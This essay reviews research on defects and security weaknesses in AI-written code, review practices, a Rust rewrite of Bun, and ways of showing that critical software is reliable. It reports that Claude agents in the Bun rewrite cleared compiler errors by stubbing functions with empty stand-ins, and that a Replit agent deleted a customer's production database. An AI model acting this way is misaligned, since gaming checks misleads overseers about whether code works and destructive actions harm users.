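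Both tests included Haiku 4.5. About half of its programs passed Blain and Noiseux's detector, but fewer than a third passed Surikov's tools, so the choice of prompts and tools can matter as much as the choice of model. Both sets of prompts also concentrate on tasks where weaknesses are likely. In a study Surikov cites, Schreiber and Tippe examined 7,703 GitHub files that people had attributed to AI and found weaknesses in only 12.1 percent.

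Asking models for secure code helped little. In a pilot with 50 prompts, Blain and Noiseux told five models to follow good security practice, and the share of vulnerable programs fell only from 64.8 to 60.8 percent. Specific feedback worked better. Surikov returned each program to the model with comments from a reviewing model and the warnings from the two tools, and the average number of warnings fell by 57 percent. Surikov used the same tools to measure the result, so some of this improvement may come from code that avoids their warnings without being less defective. Between 15 and 22 percent of the repairs also introduced a new kind of warning, compared with the one in seven corrections (about 14 percent) that Hatton cites as faulty for human programmers.

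### The same function written twice

The main study by Improta and colleagues used older models: GPT-3.5 for Python and Java, gpt-oss-20B for C, and DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder for all three languages. Each model received the first line of a human-written function and the programmer's short description of it. The AI versions were about half as long as the human ones, so the comparison depends on whether one counts warnings per function or per line.

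The table shows the AI model with the fewest warnings in each language. The figures per thousand lines are rough estimates based on average function length. The Python figures exclude warnings about using parts of a program that other programmers have marked as internal, because these make up nearly half of the warnings in human code and people often break this rule on purpose.

| Language | Writer | Warnings per function | Warnings per KLOC |
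|---|---|---|---|
| Python | People | 0.80 | 62 |
| Python | GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 92 |
| Java | People | 0.91 | 65 |
| Java | Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.56 | 81 |
| C | People | 0.80 | 30 |
| C | gpt-oss-20B | 0.68 | 47 |

In every language, the best AI model's code had fewer warnings per function than people's code but more per line. Counting per function is fairer if both versions do the same job, but Improta and colleagues had no practical way to test whether they did for so many functions. They think the AI versions were shorter partly because the AI left out error handling and unusual cases. A function that doesn't check whether a file exists may get no warning but crash when the file is missing.

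The security results have the same problem. In C, the human functions had more than twice as many severe warnings as those by gpt-oss-20B (13,565 against 5,941). But the human functions were 1.8 times as long, so they had only about 25 percent more severe warnings per line. In Java, AI code was clearly worse. The tools found a weakness in 3 percent of human functions and in 6 to 20 percent of AI functions, depending on the model.

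The follow-up with Claude Opus 4.8 avoids much of this difficulty, because Claude's functions were nearly as long as the human ones in Python and Java and about four fifths as long in C. The difference in security was clearest in Python, where 28 percent of Claude's functions and 15.5 percent of the human ones had a weakness. Fifteen of Claude's Python functions (7.5 percent) had a severe weakness, compared with three of the human ones (1.5 percent). Claude's Python code had 26 warnings that an attacker could run commands on the computer, and the human code had eight.

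This test was probably somewhat unfair to Claude. Improta and colleagues chose tasks on which code from at least two of the older models had produced several warnings of the same kind, regardless of how the human functions did. Claude had one attempt at each function and could not run its code, while many of the human functions had presumably been in use for years. On the other hand, Claude may have seen some of the human functions in training.

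### Code that people accepted

Mao and colleagues searched GitHub for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and identified the function or file each comment described. They compared that code with human code of similar size from the same project, in the same language, written before the project's first known use of AI. CodeQL raised 10.04 alerts per thousand lines in the AI code and 13.56 in the human code. High-risk alerts were about equally common, at 0.51 and 0.52 per thousand lines.

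Code with no effect, such as a variable that nothing uses, accounts for roughly 70 percent of the difference in alert density. It triggered about 51 percent of the alerts in human code and 45 percent of those in AI code. Without these alerts, the densities would be about 6.6 for human code and 5.6 for AI code.

Mao and colleagues' results by language contradict those of Improta and colleagues. In the projects they studied, AI code had a higher density of high-risk alerts in C, and human code did in Java and Python. In the main study by Improta and colleagues, AI code did worse in Java and Python, and human code had the most severe warnings in C. Neither result is a good enough reason to choose a particular language for AI-written code.

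There was little difference after a week in how often people had changed the AI and human code, but within 30 and 90 days they had changed the AI code more often and were slightly more likely to have fixed it. However, Mao and colleagues took the human code from periods when a project's size was stable, so some of the extra changes to AI code may have happened only because the project was busier by then.

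Liu and colleagues examined commits (saved sets of changes) labeled by one of five AI tools. They ran static analysis on the code before and after each commit to see which warnings it added. About 9 percent of the commits added at least one warning, and together they added 484,366. Most of these warnings (89.3 percent) were for "code smells", which make a program harder to maintain but not necessarily wrong. Only about 0.5 percent of the commits added a correctness warning, and 1.7 percent added a security warning. The AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but they added about 1.5 times as many security warnings as they removed.

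Of the warnings that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7 percent were still there in the latest version of each project. The share was similar for warnings more than nine months old (22.8 percent) and those less than three months old (21.3 percent), which suggests that people remove most such problems early or not at all. Some warnings disappeared only because somebody deleted or rewrote the file.

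The figure for human code could be higher than 22.7 percent, so the AI figure alone does not show neglect. Liu and colleagues did not compare the two because many programmers use AI without leaving a trace, which made it impossible to identify purely human commits reliably.

### Why these comparisons can mislead

Most of these studies count static analysis warnings, which are a poor guide to failures, as the Coverity scans showed.

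People also give AI different work from what they do themselves. In this invented example, AI-written code has more defects per thousand lines than human-written code on both easy and hard tasks.

| | Defects per KLOC, easy tasks | Defects per KLOC, hard tasks | Share of code for easy tasks | Defects per KLOC overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2 | 20 | 50% | 11 |
| AI | 3 | 25 | 90% | 5.2 |

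In the last column alone, AI code appears to have half as many defects. Mao and colleagues found signs that people do choose where to use AI. Commits with AI code were smaller than human ones, and a smaller share came in the 30 days before a release (62 percent, compared with 69 percent). Comparisons between tools need the same caution. Liu and colleagues found that 7.5 percent of Copilot's commits and 14.8 percent of Gemini's added a warning, but the two tools may have been used for quite different work.

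Mao and colleagues matched code within a project, which removes some of these differences. Improta and colleagues gave AI and people the same task, which removes more, but means that their result describes unreviewed first drafts.

Review can leave AI code with fewer defects than human code even if the AI drafts had more. Suppose AI drafts have 20 defects per thousand lines and wary reviewers catch 60 percent of them, while human drafts have 12 and more trusting reviewers catch a quarter. The accepted AI code would have 8 defects per thousand lines and the human code 9. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of such filtering. It covers mistakes found in programmers' conversations with ChatGPT and in later repairs to accepted code. The mistake was a wrong overall method in 54 of the 453 exchanges where the AI had made one, but in only seven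 of the 230 repairs. Programmers had apparently rejected most such code before it got into a project. Users care about the defects that remain after review, but a company that plans to review less needs to know the defect rate before review.

Errors in identifying AI code seem to matter less. Mao and colleagues checked 100 functions by hand and found that 87 were really AI-written. If the other 13 percent had the same alert density as human code, the true figure for AI code would be about 9.5 alerts per KLOC instead of 10.04. A bigger worry is that people who openly label their AI code may be more careful or less experienced than those who don't.

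### Typical AI mistakes

Tufano and colleagues collected AI mistakes from conversations, repairs and 20 interviews, and sorted them into 87 types. Because they collected only mistakes, their list can't show how often AI makes each one, or whether people make it less often. Eight of the 20 interviewees thought many of the mistakes resembled those people make.

AI models sometimes call functions that do not exist. Tufano and colleagues recorded nearly 70 cases of invented functions or attributes. In a language such as Java or C, the compiler normally rejects these at once, but a Python program may run until it reaches the faulty line. Liu and colleagues found that 23,856 of the 28,931 correctness warnings were about undefined names. In one case, the coding agent Devin changed a function in Firecrawl, a popular web-scraping tool, so that it passed on an undefined value called "cache", and the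 defect stayed in the code for 42 days. A free tool can detect such mistakes in seconds, so a project can refuse any change that contains one.

Mistakes are harder to catch when the AI calls a function that exists but does something else. A programmer at Microsoft's TypeAgent project had to repair code in which Copilot had called "selectRelevantChunks" instead of "selectChunks". In another case, ChatGPT used 20 for the Caps Lock key, but in the library it was using, 20 meant the letter T. Both programs looked reasonable, and a reviewer would have needed to know the library to see the problem.

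AI tools also commonly misinterpret what programmers want or lose track of it. Copilot sorted the options in a poll alphabetically although nobody had asked for that. ChatGPT added a feature to a program on request, then dropped it a few messages later while adding something else. Programmers can catch dropped features by rerunning all the earlier tests after every change, as companies did in Hoare's account.

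Some mistakes in AI-written code come from the programmer's instructions. Tufano and colleagues could identify the cause of 186 mistakes, and in 70 of them the instructions had been incomplete, ambiguous or wrong. A better model might ask for clarification, but it can't account for a requirement that nobody has mentioned.

Warnings about unused inputs may show where code leaves out something the programmer intended. Improta and colleagues counted about 27,000 of these warnings in Python functions written by people and 213,000 in those written by Qwen2.5-Coder. Such a warning usually means little in human code, but the model was given the first line of each function, which lists its inputs, by a programmer who presumably wanted each input to do something. A function that accepts a time limit but never uses it can run past that limit without any error message.

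AI can also write code that handles the examples it has seen and little else. One programmer asked ChatGPT to extract the items from receipts, and it kept adjusting a text pattern to handle each new receipt. The pattern relied on details of those receipts and eventually made the program crash. A coding agent that revises a program until it passes a set of tests could go wrong in the same way, although there is little data on how often this happens. Hoare's advice to hold back some tests until the last minute would help, as long as the agent can't see them.

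Tests that AI models write also need checking. Several interviewees said these tests covered too little. In the conversations and repairs, the usual problem was a test that expected the wrong answer. As with specifications, a model that writes both the program and the test can make the same mistake in both.

Complexity is a poor guide to defects in AI code, though reviewers often look hardest at complicated code. Improta and colleagues found that most of the link between complexity and warnings disappeared once they allowed for length, whether people or AI wrote the code. AI code also tends to look tidy, and 19 of the 20 people Tufano and colleagues interviewed mentioned subtle mistakes that are hard to spot by reading. A reviewer should therefore start from the requirements and check that the code meets each one, including when input is empty, missing or malformed.

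Having an AI model review its own code can also help. In Blain and Noiseux's pilot, models recognised the problem in 70 of the 89 vulnerable programs they had written. However, the review included no safe programs, so a model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 100 percent.

### Do newer models make fewer mistakes?

Newer models write more complete code, but there is no clear evidence that security weaknesses are steadily declining. In the main study by Improta and colleagues, 15.5 percent of DeepSeek-Coder's Java functions were empty or invalid, and all the older models wrote much shorter functions than people did. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote functions nearly as long as people's, with a similar mix of defects. The researchers chose the 600 tasks because the older models had made particular kinds of mistakes on them, and Claude made at least one mistake of the same kind on 63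 percent of them. This selection means the older models' scores on those tasks can't serve as a baseline.

Comparing successive models from the same company gives mixed results.

| Older model | Newer model | Measure | Older | Newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Vulnerable programs | 62.4% | 54.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Scout | Vulnerable programs | 58.4% | 60.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Programs with a security warning | 53% | 65% |

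The first two rows come from Blain and Noiseux, and the last from Surikov. With 500 prompts, the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between the Llama models could be. The Sonnet result is weaker than it looks because Surikov used only 26 prompts, so a gap of 12 percentage points equals about three prompts on which the newer model always failed and the older one never did. Surikov also cites earlier work by Wessling, who found that 45 percent of AI-written samples failed security tests and that newer and larger models did no better.

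This contrasts with the rapid progress in finding defects, as in Anthropic's test with known logic bugs, possibly because requests for programs rarely mention security and a model may not apply its information about vulnerabilities unless somebody asks for a review. Models identified their own mistakes in 70 of 89 cases, which fits this explanation, but the small effect of asking for secure code does not fit it very well.

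All these tests may understate what the best systems could do by December 2026, because none included Claude Opus 5.5. They also covered only first drafts, whereas a coding agent can run, test and correct its program before anyone else sees it.

### Missing evidence on failures in service

Tufano and colleagues cite a Financial Times report about a series of serious outages at Amazon, which internal documents linked partly to "Gen-AI assisted changes". The link is a reason for concern, but it doesn't show that AI-assisted changes are more dangerous than others. If programmers used AI for 80 percent of all changes, we would expect about 80 percent of the outages to involve AI even if it had no effect on quality.

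To settle the question, a company would have to record which change caused each failure, how much harm the failure did, whether AI wrote the change, and how many AI-written and human-written changes caused no failures. It would also have to compare code of the same age, since most AI code is new.

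## Does AI change the overall trend?

AI has greatly increased the amount of new code, and there is no good evidence that it has lowered the number of defects per line enough to compensate. Whether software ends up with more latent defects therefore depends mainly on how quickly people remove them. Projects that also use AI to search for defects could end up with fewer, while those that use it only to write code faster will probably end up with more.

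### A model of the number of defects

Suppose programmers release V thousand lines of new code a year, d defects per thousand lines escape review and testing, and people remove a fraction r of all latent defects each year. New code adds V × d defects a year, and repairs remove r × D, where D is the number present. The number stops changing when the two are equal:

D = V × d / r

The inputs in this table are illustrative.

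| | New code per year (KLOC) | Escaped defects per KLOC | Share removed each year | Defects in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 1 | 20% | 5,000 |
| Twice the code at three quarters of the density | 2,000 | 0.75 | 20% | 7,500 |
| The same, with removal half as fast again | 2,000 | 0.75 | 30% | 5,000 |

AI could therefore write better code than people do and still leave software with one and a half times as many defects. The increase would take years to appear. In the second row, defects rise from 5,000 to 5,500 after one year and to about 6,200 after three.

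The number of defects per thousand lines that escape into released software depends heavily on review and testing. If programmers write 10 defects per thousand lines and the checks catch 90 percent, one escapes. If the checks catch only 85 percent, 1.5 escape, which adds as many defects as writing 50 percent more code at the 90 percent rate.

Defects differ enormously in how often they cause failures, and the model leaves this out, so it is a better guide to how much work remains than to how often users will see a crash.

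### How much more code?

Estimates of how much AI increases developers' output are much larger for code written than for software released. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. In that study, tools that complete a line as the programmer types raised the number of commits by 40 percent, adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140 percent, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180 percent. LeadDev reports that autonomous agents raised the number of lines written by 741 percent. According to MIT Sloan, developers who used AI produced only 50 percent more projects and 30 percent more releases.

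Only released code can fail in service, so 30 percent may be the more relevant figure. But each release may contain much more new code than before. The multiplier for V could lie almost anywhere between 1.3 and 8, and this may be the largest uncertainty in the calculation.

Demirer and colleagues also found a moderate increase in new apps across four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use. This is bad for reliability growth, which depends on use. If twice as many apps share the same total use, each gets half as much, and Bishop and Bloomfield's upper bound on each app's failure rate doubles.

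*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of changes, which a colleague normally reviews before it joins the product. The average developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, and the company's total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level.

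The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the engineers did not reach the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. He and his colleagues estimate that AI multiplied output per developer by 1.5 to 2.1. They regard this as an upper bound for the industry, because the company paid for unlimited use of AI tools and had many new projects, where the gains were largest.

### Who reviews it?

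The number of people reviewing code at that company grew by only half, so each had about twice as much to review. The company mostly closed the gap with AI reviewers.

| Share of pull requests | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| With an AI review | 19% | 84% |

Because the total number of pull requests tripled, the number that no other person reviewed rose about ninefold. Reviewers commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, but the number without any human comment quadrupled.

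Reviewers did not give AI code less attention than human code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review and received about 9 percent more comments. A study of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found that people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review on AI code than on human code.

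AI pull requests seem to get less human review because of how much each person submits. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI pull requests was typically 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared after adjusting for how much each contributor submitted. For people who ran fleets of agents, the review rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent.

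*On Autopilot?* (2026) studied contributions that people made to open-source projects with AI. It found that contributors who had written little of a project's code got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members, despite being less familiar with the code. Most pull requests written by a person and an AI together closed without any explicit review.

AI review may make up for some of this. In Anthropic's test with known logic bugs, the best model found most of them by reviewing the code, and few busy human reviewers would do as well. However, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no evidence that AI review removes the difficulties caused by the volume of code AI produces. Of the developers surveyed, 79 percent used AI to understand pull requests, but at most 23 percent let it write review comments on its own.

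### Why a steady revert rate proves little

A revert undoes an earlier change, usually because it broke something. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. The changes had also become larger, so reverts per line fell even more. This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because we would expect more reverts if less human review had let many more bad changes through.

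The rate at which programmers revert changes is weak evidence about latent defects, though. Programmers revert a change when they notice a problem soon, while the change is still easy to undo. They would never revert one over a defect that causes a failure once in a thousand years, and such defects make up much of the total in mature software. If AI makes repairs easier, programmers may also repair faulty changes they would once have reverted.

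He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer submitted 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. Either d or r in the model could have risen, because developers may have been repairing new defects that AI had introduced or clearing old ones they had never had time for. These explanations have opposite implications for the trend, and they can't be fully separated using the company's records. One check favours the second explanation, as in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was hardly more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project than a new feature. But the check did not look at which files the fixes touched, and two weeks is a short time for a defect to appear.

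### Can removal keep up?

If AI code has about as many escaped defects per line as human code, the rate of defect removal has to rise by the same factor as the volume of code. A project that removes 20 percent of its defects a year would have to remove 26 percent with 30 percent more code, and 60 percent with three times as much.

Mozilla's audit shows that a large increase in fixes is possible, at least for vulnerabilities, since its engineers fixed more of them in April 2026 than in all of 2025. Few projects have that many engineers. Volunteers who maintain a small library may receive more AI-written contributions and more AI-written bug reports, with no more time to deal with them. The trend will most likely split, with defects becoming rarer in software that many people use and somebody pays to maintain, and more common in the growing amount of software that has few users and no dedicated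 staff.

### Bun, rewritten in 11 days

Rewrites are a special case in the model because they add a lot of new code but also delete the old code and its defects. The best-documented large AI rewrite is of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser and has over 22 million downloads a month. Its programmers had written it in Zig, which, like C, requires them to manage memory by hand. Many of Bun's bugs were memory errors that Rust's compiler would reject.

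*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated all 535,496 lines of Bun into Rust in 11 days in May. Jarred Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he has an interest in the outcome. But his account is unusually detailed about what went wrong.

Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at a time. One translated a file, and two others looked for mistakes. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the first copy's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. The copies then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors. They cleared some errors by replacing the functions that caused them with empty stand-ins, until Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions. Bun's roughly 60,000 tests, with over a million individual checks, were written in a third language, so they could run on both versions. Sumner merged the new code once every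 test passed on every platform.

By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 things that had worked in Bun's Zig version and broke in the Rust one. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, in Bun's Zig code, the contents of an assertion (a built-in check) ran in every version of the program. The Rust compiler removes the equivalent assertion, and everything inside it, from the version that users receive. One assertion contained a step that the program needed, so the program failed for users even though it worked for developers.

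Another defect came from a placeholder that nobody had replaced. It cut the number of long file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded. The lower limit exposed an old mistake that Claude had copied from the Zig code. The Zig version would have written past the end of a list on Mac and Linux, whereas the Rust version stopped with an error message.

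Nineteen regressions in 780,000 lines of Rust is about 0.02 per thousand lines, far below Hoare's estimate of 1 to 10 for professionally written programs. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 19 exclude old defects that the translation preserved, and most users had not yet installed the new version. A better comparison is between the 19 regressions and the 128 bugs in the last Zig version that were gone from the new one. In one case, a program that built the same project 2,000 times used 6.7 GB of memory with the old version and 0.6 GB with the new one.

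Kelley (2026), the creator of Zig, asks in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* why a test suite that had missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be good enough for a million lines that nobody had reviewed. Kelley also argues that the main way to eliminate bugs, in any language, is to spend engineering time on them. The first objection is right about the tests, which could show only that the two versions agreed on the cases they covered. The 19 regressions were in cases the tests missed. But the case for the rewrite rests as much on the Rust compiler, which rejects many memory errors whether or not anyone has thought to test for them.

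The compiler gives more protection when it checks more of the code. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen objects that the new version has so many "unsafe" blocks that it may not deliver the promised memory safety. These blocks hold about 4 percent of the Rust code, roughly the same share as in Android, where Rust has worked very well. Bun's unsafe code may be riskier, because much of it was translated directly from code that managed memory by hand, and Bun still relies on large C and C++ libraries.

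The first stable version of Bun in Rust came out on 20 August. Reports since then are mostly good, although nobody has published a full count of defects from the translation. Prisma, which runs customers' programs on Bun, had memory leaks and failed connections with the old version, and says the new one handled the same tests perfectly. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) lists 166 fixed issues in October, but it's impossible to tell from that total how many the translation had caused. *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier* (Allam, 2026) mentions security fixes later that month. The two it describes concern a decompression component and a compromised certificate authority, so the translation probably didn't cause those problems.

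Bun seems to have lost less from the rewrite than the usual argument about new code suggests. A line-by-line translation copies the fixes made over years of use, along with the remaining bugs, whereas a redesign discards those fixes. Bun also has enough users to expose new defects quickly. A power station's control system would not have that many users or, in most cases, a million existing checks, and its operators could not accept regressions like Bun's first 19.

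The pace of development after the translation may be a greater risk to Bun than the translation itself. Piirainen reports that the project had over 5,000 open pull requests shortly before the August release, and that in one month a bot made 15,800 commits and Sumner made 790. At that pace, people can read only a small part of what changes.

### Outages that operators blamed on AI

More changes would cause more outages even if each change were as safe as before. If one in a thousand changes causes an outage, a company that makes 10,000 changes a year will have 10 outages. With 3.1 times as many changes, it will have 31.

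There is little public evidence that AI-written changes are causing outages, because few operators say whether AI wrote the change behind an outage. The most important example is the Amazon outages that internal documents partly linked to AI. In July 2025 a Replit coding agent deleted a customer's production database, and Replit's chief executive publicly apologised. The agent did this while it had access to a live system, so reviewing the code it wrote would not have prevented the deletion.

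Recording whether AI or a person wrote a change will also become less informative, because few human changes will be left for comparison. By April 2026, about 90 percent of pull requests at the company studied by He and colleagues were labeled as AI-written.

### Code that nobody reads

Some programmers have stopped reading AI-written code. In July 2026 Robert C. Martin, whose book *Clean Code* taught a generation of programmers to write code for human readers, said he no longer read the code his AI agents wrote. He said this was the only way to benefit from their speed. He relied instead on what he called "extreme constraints", including tests, quality measurements and mutation testing, in which a tool inserts small errors into a program to check whether its tests detect them.

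Mark Seemann, another well-known writer on programming, first asked in *Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026) how anyone could know that unread code was correct. Seemann then conceded that reading had never been foolproof, and that an AI process only has to be better than the human one it replaces. Seemann does not claim that AI has reached that point, but sees no inherent barrier to it. By then Martin had backed away from using the constraints himself, which suggests that these practices are still unsettled.

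The difference between read and unread code is also smaller in practice than it appears in this debate. At the company with the doubling target, people approved about half of all pull requests without a written comment, both before and after AI. Some of those reviewers surely read the code carefully, but nobody can tell how many.

Still, constraints work only if they capture what people want, and agents can satisfy them in unhelpful ways. Claude's empty functions in Bun satisfied the compiler, and the assertion that vanished from the released version was in code that had passed every test. Seemann similarly says that human programmers who write their tests first most often go wrong by not thinking of a test they need. Mutation testing doesn't help much here, because it shows whether the tests protect what the program already does, and a missing feature has no code to alter. Martin's approach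 therefore needs somebody to keep examining what the agents produce, at least in samples, and to add a constraint whenever the agents find a new way round the old ones. Sumner did this for most of the 11 days, reading the agents' output and changing their instructions when something looked wrong.

Seemann thinks the harder problem is liability. Even if unread code has fewer defects than any human team's, some defects will reach users. A company can fix a misaligned button or a wrong discount and apologise, but after a fatal dose of radiation, a court will look for a person to hold responsible, probably whoever approved the release. Seemann compares this person to the driver of a Tesla in Denmark, where the authorities approved the car's self-driving system in June 2026 on condition that the driver remains responsible.

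## How can anyone show that critical software is reliable enough?

Whoever approves safety-critical software needs evidence that it will rarely fail. Testing can provide this for modest targets, such as one failure in 10,000 hours, but not for the strictest ones, such as one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, because the tests would take hundreds of thousands of years. Running several versions of a program helps less than one might expect, because different programmers tend to make the same mistakes, and so do different AI models. Safety standards therefore mostly set requirements for how people build and check the software. They don't rule out AI-written code, as long as people or trusted tools check all of it.

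### Targets and test times

The best-known target comes from civil aviation, which allows fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that a system that just met this target would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. The target is not excessive, because an aircraft has many critical systems. Some targets are stricter. Littlewood and Strigini mention a processor for urban trains that had to fail less than once in 10¹² hours.

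Suppose a program fails at random, on average p times an hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−pt). To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below p, a tester needs a failure-free run so long that a program with rate p would get through it only 5 percent of the time:

e^(−pt) = 0.05, so t = ln 20 / p ≈ 3/p

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Failure-free testing needed |
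|---|---|
| One in 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours, or about four months |
| One in 10,000 hours | 30,000 hours, or 3.4 years |
| One in 10 million hours | 3,400 years |
| One in a billion hours | about 340,000 years |

If the program fails once during the test, the amount of testing required rises from 3/p to about 4.7/p. If programmers then repair the defect, a cautious tester would restart the test in case the repair added a new defect.

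Hours in service accumulate faster than test hours, but still too slowly. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need a century to reach three billion hours. By then the airlines would have replaced every aircraft, and the software would have changed many times.

Simulation could in principle supply the hours. A million simulated copies, each running at normal speed, would reach three billion hours in about four months. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), a review of the debate after 20 years, accepts that faster computers have made very extensive simulated testing feasible. But it points out that the main doubt then shifts to the simulator and to whatever decides if each output is correct. For example, if the simulator never produces a stuck sensor, the testing can't show how the software would handle one.

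Testing is much more useful for systems that rarely have to act, such as a reactor's shutdown system. Showing that such a system fails less than once in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 realistic simulated demands, which is feasible. Even for these systems, the required reliability has exceeded what the evidence supports. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor needed a failure probability of one in 10 million. Twenty years later, the design for a new British reactor required one in a billion.

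### The case against putting a number on it

Two papers published in 1993 argued that no other statistical method closes the gap. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, first examined reliability growth models, which use a program's past failures to predict its future failure rate. The paper took one program from an earlier experiment and extended its failure trend. To reach a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, programmers would have had to remove 23 defects, and finding the last one alone would have taken about 340,000 years of testing. The National Research Council later judged that such models have "at best, limited use" for predicting the reliability of software still in development.

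Littlewood and Strigini asked how far other evidence could support a claim. They started with somebody who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. On their assumptions, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After software has run for a year without failure, the chance of another failure-free year is 50 percent, and the chance of ten more is 9 percent. For even odds that it will run another billion hours without failure, someone must already have watched it do so for a billion hours. Anyone who reaches that confidence sooner must have based most of it on something other than watching the software run.

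A developer's good record is only limited evidence that its next system will be reliable enough. If a method has produced n successful systems in n attempts, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the next one will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes in eight attempts, the next system still has a one-in-ten chance of missing its target. In practice the evidence is even weaker, because nobody can confirm that the first eight systems met a target of one in a billion.

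Few people disputed the mathematics, but people drew opposite conclusions from it. In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini describe respected practitioners who thought that demanding failure probabilities for design faults wasted resources and invited self-delusion. Others argued that because nobody could demonstrate such a probability, aviation was right to certify software without one. Littlewood and Strigini rejected both views. The two groups disagreed about which practices make accidents rare enough, which they could not settle without estimating how often accidents would happen.

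Ashmore, who worked at a British defence laboratory, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. An engineer who merely follows a standard in such a case may miss a chance to reduce the risk. Littlewood and Strigini would probably agree. Other writers often credited them with the claim that tests cannot show a failure rate lower than about one in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, but they denied ever having set a fixed limit.

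The most practical response is to build systems that depend less on their software. If a mechanical valve or a second, simpler system can prevent most accidents, the program has to work correctly only 9,999 times in 10,000, and a few years of testing can support the claim that it does.

### Two versions of a program

Redundancy works very well for hardware. If two pumps each fail on one demand in 10,000, for unrelated reasons, both will fail on one demand in 100 million. Two copies of the same program gain nothing from redundancy because both contain the same defects. In N-version programming, separate teams therefore write N versions of a program from one specification, and the system compares their outputs or takes a majority vote.

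The calculation depends almost entirely on how often the versions fail for the same reason. Suppose two versions each fail once in 10,000 demands, and a tenth of those failures have a shared cause. Both versions then fail together at least once in 100,000 demands. That is a tenth as often as one version fails, but a thousand times as often as both would fail together if their failures were independent.

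Butler and Finelli showed that testing cannot rule out shared causes of failure at the strictest reliability levels. In one of their examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure. An engineer who concluded that the versions fail independently would underestimate the failure rate of a three-version system by a factor of more than 300.

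Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs.

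The individual programs were good. Six never failed, and 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9 percent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently, the expected number would have been 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. For example, the programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. Several programmers checked only whether the angle at one point was zero, forgetting that it is 180 degrees when that point lies between the other two. Knight and Leveson found no ambiguity in the specification that would explain such mistakes. The shared faults they first analysed all affected programs from both universities, so common teaching at one of them was not the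 reason. Some parts of a problem are harder than others, and different people make mistakes in those same parts.

Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. The fairest objection is that most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees. Later experiments with better training and more stable specifications had far fewer joint failures. Knight and Leveson said that the method's benefit may be smaller than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that the method was useless.

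Engineers already relied on the method in 1986, often in a safer form than voting. The Airbus A310 had two programs for its slats and flaps, and if their outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected and backup procedures took over. Swedish railways ran two signalling programs and turned the lights red if the programs' outputs differed. Both designs work well where stopping is safe, but neither detects an error when both programs give the same wrong answer.

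### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

N-version programming never spread widely, partly because each extra version cost about as much as the first. Coding agents have made extra versions cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with the original specification. They asked 23 AI models from several companies to write one version each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

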